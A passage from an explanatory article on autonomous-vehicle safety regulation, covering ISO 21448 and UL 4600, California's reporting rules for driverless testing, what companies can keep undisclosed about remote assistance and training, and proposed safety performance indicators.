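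Two voluntary industry standards describe part of the method. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun shining into a working camera. Engineers who follow it look for dangerous situations they don't yet know about as well as reducing the known ones. UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should contain and calls for independent assessment, but it doesn't set a number of miles or tests to pass. California's definition of a safety case covers "safety of the intended function", the subject of ISO 21448, and refers to "relevant standards and best practices" without naming either document.

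### What companies can keep to themselves

California's testing rules require reports of crashes, system failures, miles driven, hard braking and immobilisations (when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and someone has to drive or retrieve it). Some of these reports could reveal sensor faults. A hard-braking report must state what the car identified as the reason for braking, and one option is "no recognized object", so repeated reports of that kind could expose phantom obstacles. But if a car mistakes spray for a vehicle, the report will list a vehicle, and if it misses a real obstacle, it will not brake and there will be no hard-braking report.

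System-failure reports cover only cars with a test driver who takes over. If a driverless car loses a camera and continues safely, or pulls off the road by itself, the incident does not have to appear in either the failure reports or the immobilisation reports. An outsider would need to count these successes to calculate a failure rate.

None of the five reports covers how often remote assistants step in or how many of their answers are wrong. Seven companies also refused to tell Senator Markey how often their assistants step in. An answer like the one in Austin would appear in the five reports only if the car also braked hard or got stuck.

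Even less information is available about training. California's rules list 14 elements of core safety information, and none specifically covers the people whose demonstrations, corrections or ratings shaped the software. A company does not have to state how often its raters disagreed or whether it tested what happens when they are wrong. It can also ask to redact confidential business information from its submission, but must justify each redaction. A regulator can demand more during an investigation, as NHTSA did over Tesla's cameras, but usually only after crashes have happened.

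Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the drafting of UL 4600, has long argued that mileage and average crash rates are not enough. He asks for independent review of the safety case and for safety performance indicators, measurements that reveal when one of the case's assumptions no longer holds. He also argues that a low average crash rate does not excuse shifting risk onto particular groups. This objection applies to the construction workers in California.

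One indicator could be the share of freeway closures that cars enter, published for each software version along with the number of closures encountered. Another could be the share of remote-assistance answers that a second person, looking at better information afterwards, judges to be wrong. Companies could calculate both from records they probably already keep, and the first would have given warning in October, without anyone having to wait for a crash or a viral video.
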